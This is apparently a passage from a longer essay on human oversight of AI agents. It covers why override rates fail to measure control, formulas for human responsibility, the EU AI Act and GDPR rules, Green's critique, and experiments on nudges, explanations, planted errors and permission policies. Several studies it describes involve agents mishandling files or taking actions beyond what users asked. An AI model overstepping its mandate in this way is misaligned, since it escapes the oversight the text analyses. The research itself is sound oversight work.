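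Sometimes an analyst can't tell what an action will do, even by reviewing the request closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a short script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

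### Why an override rate does not measure control

An organisation might want to use the override rate as a simple test of whether its analysts are in control. Suppose the controller chooses wrongly in a share $e$ of cases, and the analyst overrides a share $h$ of its wrong choices and a share $f$ of its right ones. The override rate is

$$o = e\,h + (1-e)\,f$$

With $e = 0.1$, an analyst who catches every error and overrides nothing else ($h=1$, $f=0$) has the same 10 per cent override rate as an analyst who overrides one choice in ten at random ($h=f=0.1$).

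An override rate of zero is hardly more informative. If the controller is wrong in 1 per cent of its choices and a diligent analyst catches 80 per cent of its errors, the chance that this analyst overrides nothing in a hundred choices is $(1-0.008)^{100}$, or about 45 per cent. A long run without overrides is some evidence of inattention only if someone knows from another source that the controller was making mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that frequent approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and that software which learns from past approvals could wrongly treat such approvals as signs of trust.

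A more elaborate measure comes from Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They define a person's share of causal responsibility over many decisions as

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Z$ is the action that takes place and $Y$ is everything the system observed, inferred and selected. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, which measures its uncertainty, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Y$. The person's share is 0 if the system's choice determines what happens, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the system's choice makes no difference.

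Suppose the controller proposes port records half the time and satellite images the other half. An analyst who never overrides has a share of 0, whether they checked every proposal or none. An analyst who swaps one proposal in ten at random has a share of 0.47, and one who ignores the controller and tosses a coin has a share of 1. The formula therefore measures how much the analyst influences the choice, not how well they judge the proposals. Douer and Meyer also note that it can't be applied directly while learning or fatigue is changing how much the person contributes. Measurement is most needed in that situation.

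For a single past decision, they compare what the person believed with what they would have believed from the system's information alone ($x_S$) and from their own information alone ($x_H$):

$$\text{Resp}(x) = \frac{D(x, x_S)}{D(x, x_S) + D(x, x_H)}$$

$D$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities. The formula assumes that the person combines the information rationally. If an analyst knows nothing about the freighter beyond what the agent has displayed, $x$ equals $x_S$ and the share is 0, even if the analyst then overrides the agent. The share is useful for judging control because it helps identify analysts who can disagree but have no independent grounds for doing so.

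A third formula scores how reasonable the person's action was as $e^{U(\text{chosen}) - U(\text{best})}$, where $U$ is expected utility. The score depends on the scale used for utility, so anyone using it to assign blame would first have to justify that scale. For example, an action 3 points worse than the best would score 0.05 if each point counted as one unit of utility, but 0.74 if ten points counted as one unit.

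### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the situation, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

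Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an agent that only a national intelligence service uses, but it could cover one that helps the police evaluate evidence.

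These provisions address most of the conditions for meaningful control, but mainly as abilities the overseer must have. As Mitchell and colleagues complain, governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at every decision point. Article 14 also concerns the system's output, so it fits the case of an analyst who receives a bad answer better than that of an analyst whose agent never examined the right question.

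Data protection law deals more directly with what the person does. The EU's general data protection regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities explained how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without any actual influence on it does not count. An analyst who reads everything and agrees should therefore pass this test, while one who never looks should fail. An inspector couldn't tell them apart from their override rates, however, and would need to ask what each of them had read and how long they had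 spent on it.

### Green's criticism and the replies to it

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that requirements like these achieve much. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that because the policies appear to offer protection they don't provide, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and to shift the blame for failures to front-line staff. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

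Experiments with planted errors in medicine and coding support the first objection. One reply is that people sometimes catch mistakes, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did, though they caught too few to make a bad tool safe.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that oversight of current agents works badly, but blame the way developers and employers have set it up. They want developers to build in pauses and displays that help people follow the agent's work, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. Their position is promising only if such measures work, so Green's demand for evidence also applies to it.

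Another reply is that human involvement has purposes other than catching errors. Fourati and colleagues argue that people may need to inspect, contest or authorise outcomes for which they remain accountable, even if the machine is highly capable. Green's worry about blame has some force here, since it is unfair to hold analysts accountable for choices they had no realistic chance of judging. Green seems right that agencies should not treat the override button as a reason to trust the controller, but it does not follow that they should remove the button.

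### Remedies that researchers have tested

Slowing people down is one way to make them think. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made participants wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so using them may make analysts less willing to accept the agent. Near a deadline, a delay could also do more harm than the error it prevents.

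Explanations have a poor record when they appear indiscriminately. In an experiment reported in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes or reoffending with a model's advice, and some also saw a language model's explanation of how each fact might support that advice. The explanations did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers had asked the language model to justify each recommendation, so it produced justifications for wrong recommendations too. A program that learned which explanations to show, and showed fewer of them, did improve accuracy and reduce overreliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

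Citations can make people more likely to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who answered questions first alone and then with a language model. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong adopted its correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without one. But doctors who had been right resisted its incorrect advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent without a citation. Overall accuracy still rose with the model's help, from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. An agent that attaches a source to every proposed search could have the same effect on analysts.

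**Warnings about particular cases.** The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, with planted errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general and case-specific cues together, so it doesn't show which helped. The lights came from three other language models. If those models shared ChatGPT's mistake, they would presumably give it a green light, and the doctor would be more confident in a wrong answer.

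Airport security services project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An agency could similarly plant a few bad proposals, with the software set to prevent them from running. This would measure $h$ directly, which override logs can't do, but it takes many trials. If an analyst catches 15 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent, and an analyst who runs a few dozen searches can't reasonably be given 20 false ones. Pooling the results across an office would be more practical. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can expose a failure of oversight, but it didn't test whether people become more careful when they know that some errors are deliberate.

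If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, showing fewer should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

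| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Fewer prompts did not produce more careful decisions. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 81 per cent of them, then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Some of the excessive actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was not always a mistake. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after random assignment had ended. An 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter much, and fewer prompts might help more over a working day. But participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control does not indicate how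 much of the agent's overreach people will stop.

The kind of decision seems to matter as well as the number. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for another draft, and people who edit plans sometimes spoil good ones. Even so, users engage more with plans than with single commands, and a plan shows them the agent's direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said that they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms moving towards this kind of oversight, by letting people review plans, change proposed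 actions and redirect the agent in the middle of a task.

For an analysis agent, this suggests asking the analyst to approve the hypotheses and main sources at the start, and again whenever the evidence changes the direction of the search. The controller could handle routine searches alone and ask before any that are hard to undo, such as a query to another agency. It could also ask when two actions have nearly equal values, because even a small piece of the analyst's private knowledge could then change which is better.

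However, when a controller selects which decisions to refer to the analyst, the analyst never sees the rest. If its model has high confidence in a wrong estimate about a source, the controller will not refer decisions about that source. A designer can guard against this by showing the analyst a random sample of the decisions the controller did not refer, together with the alternatives it rejected.
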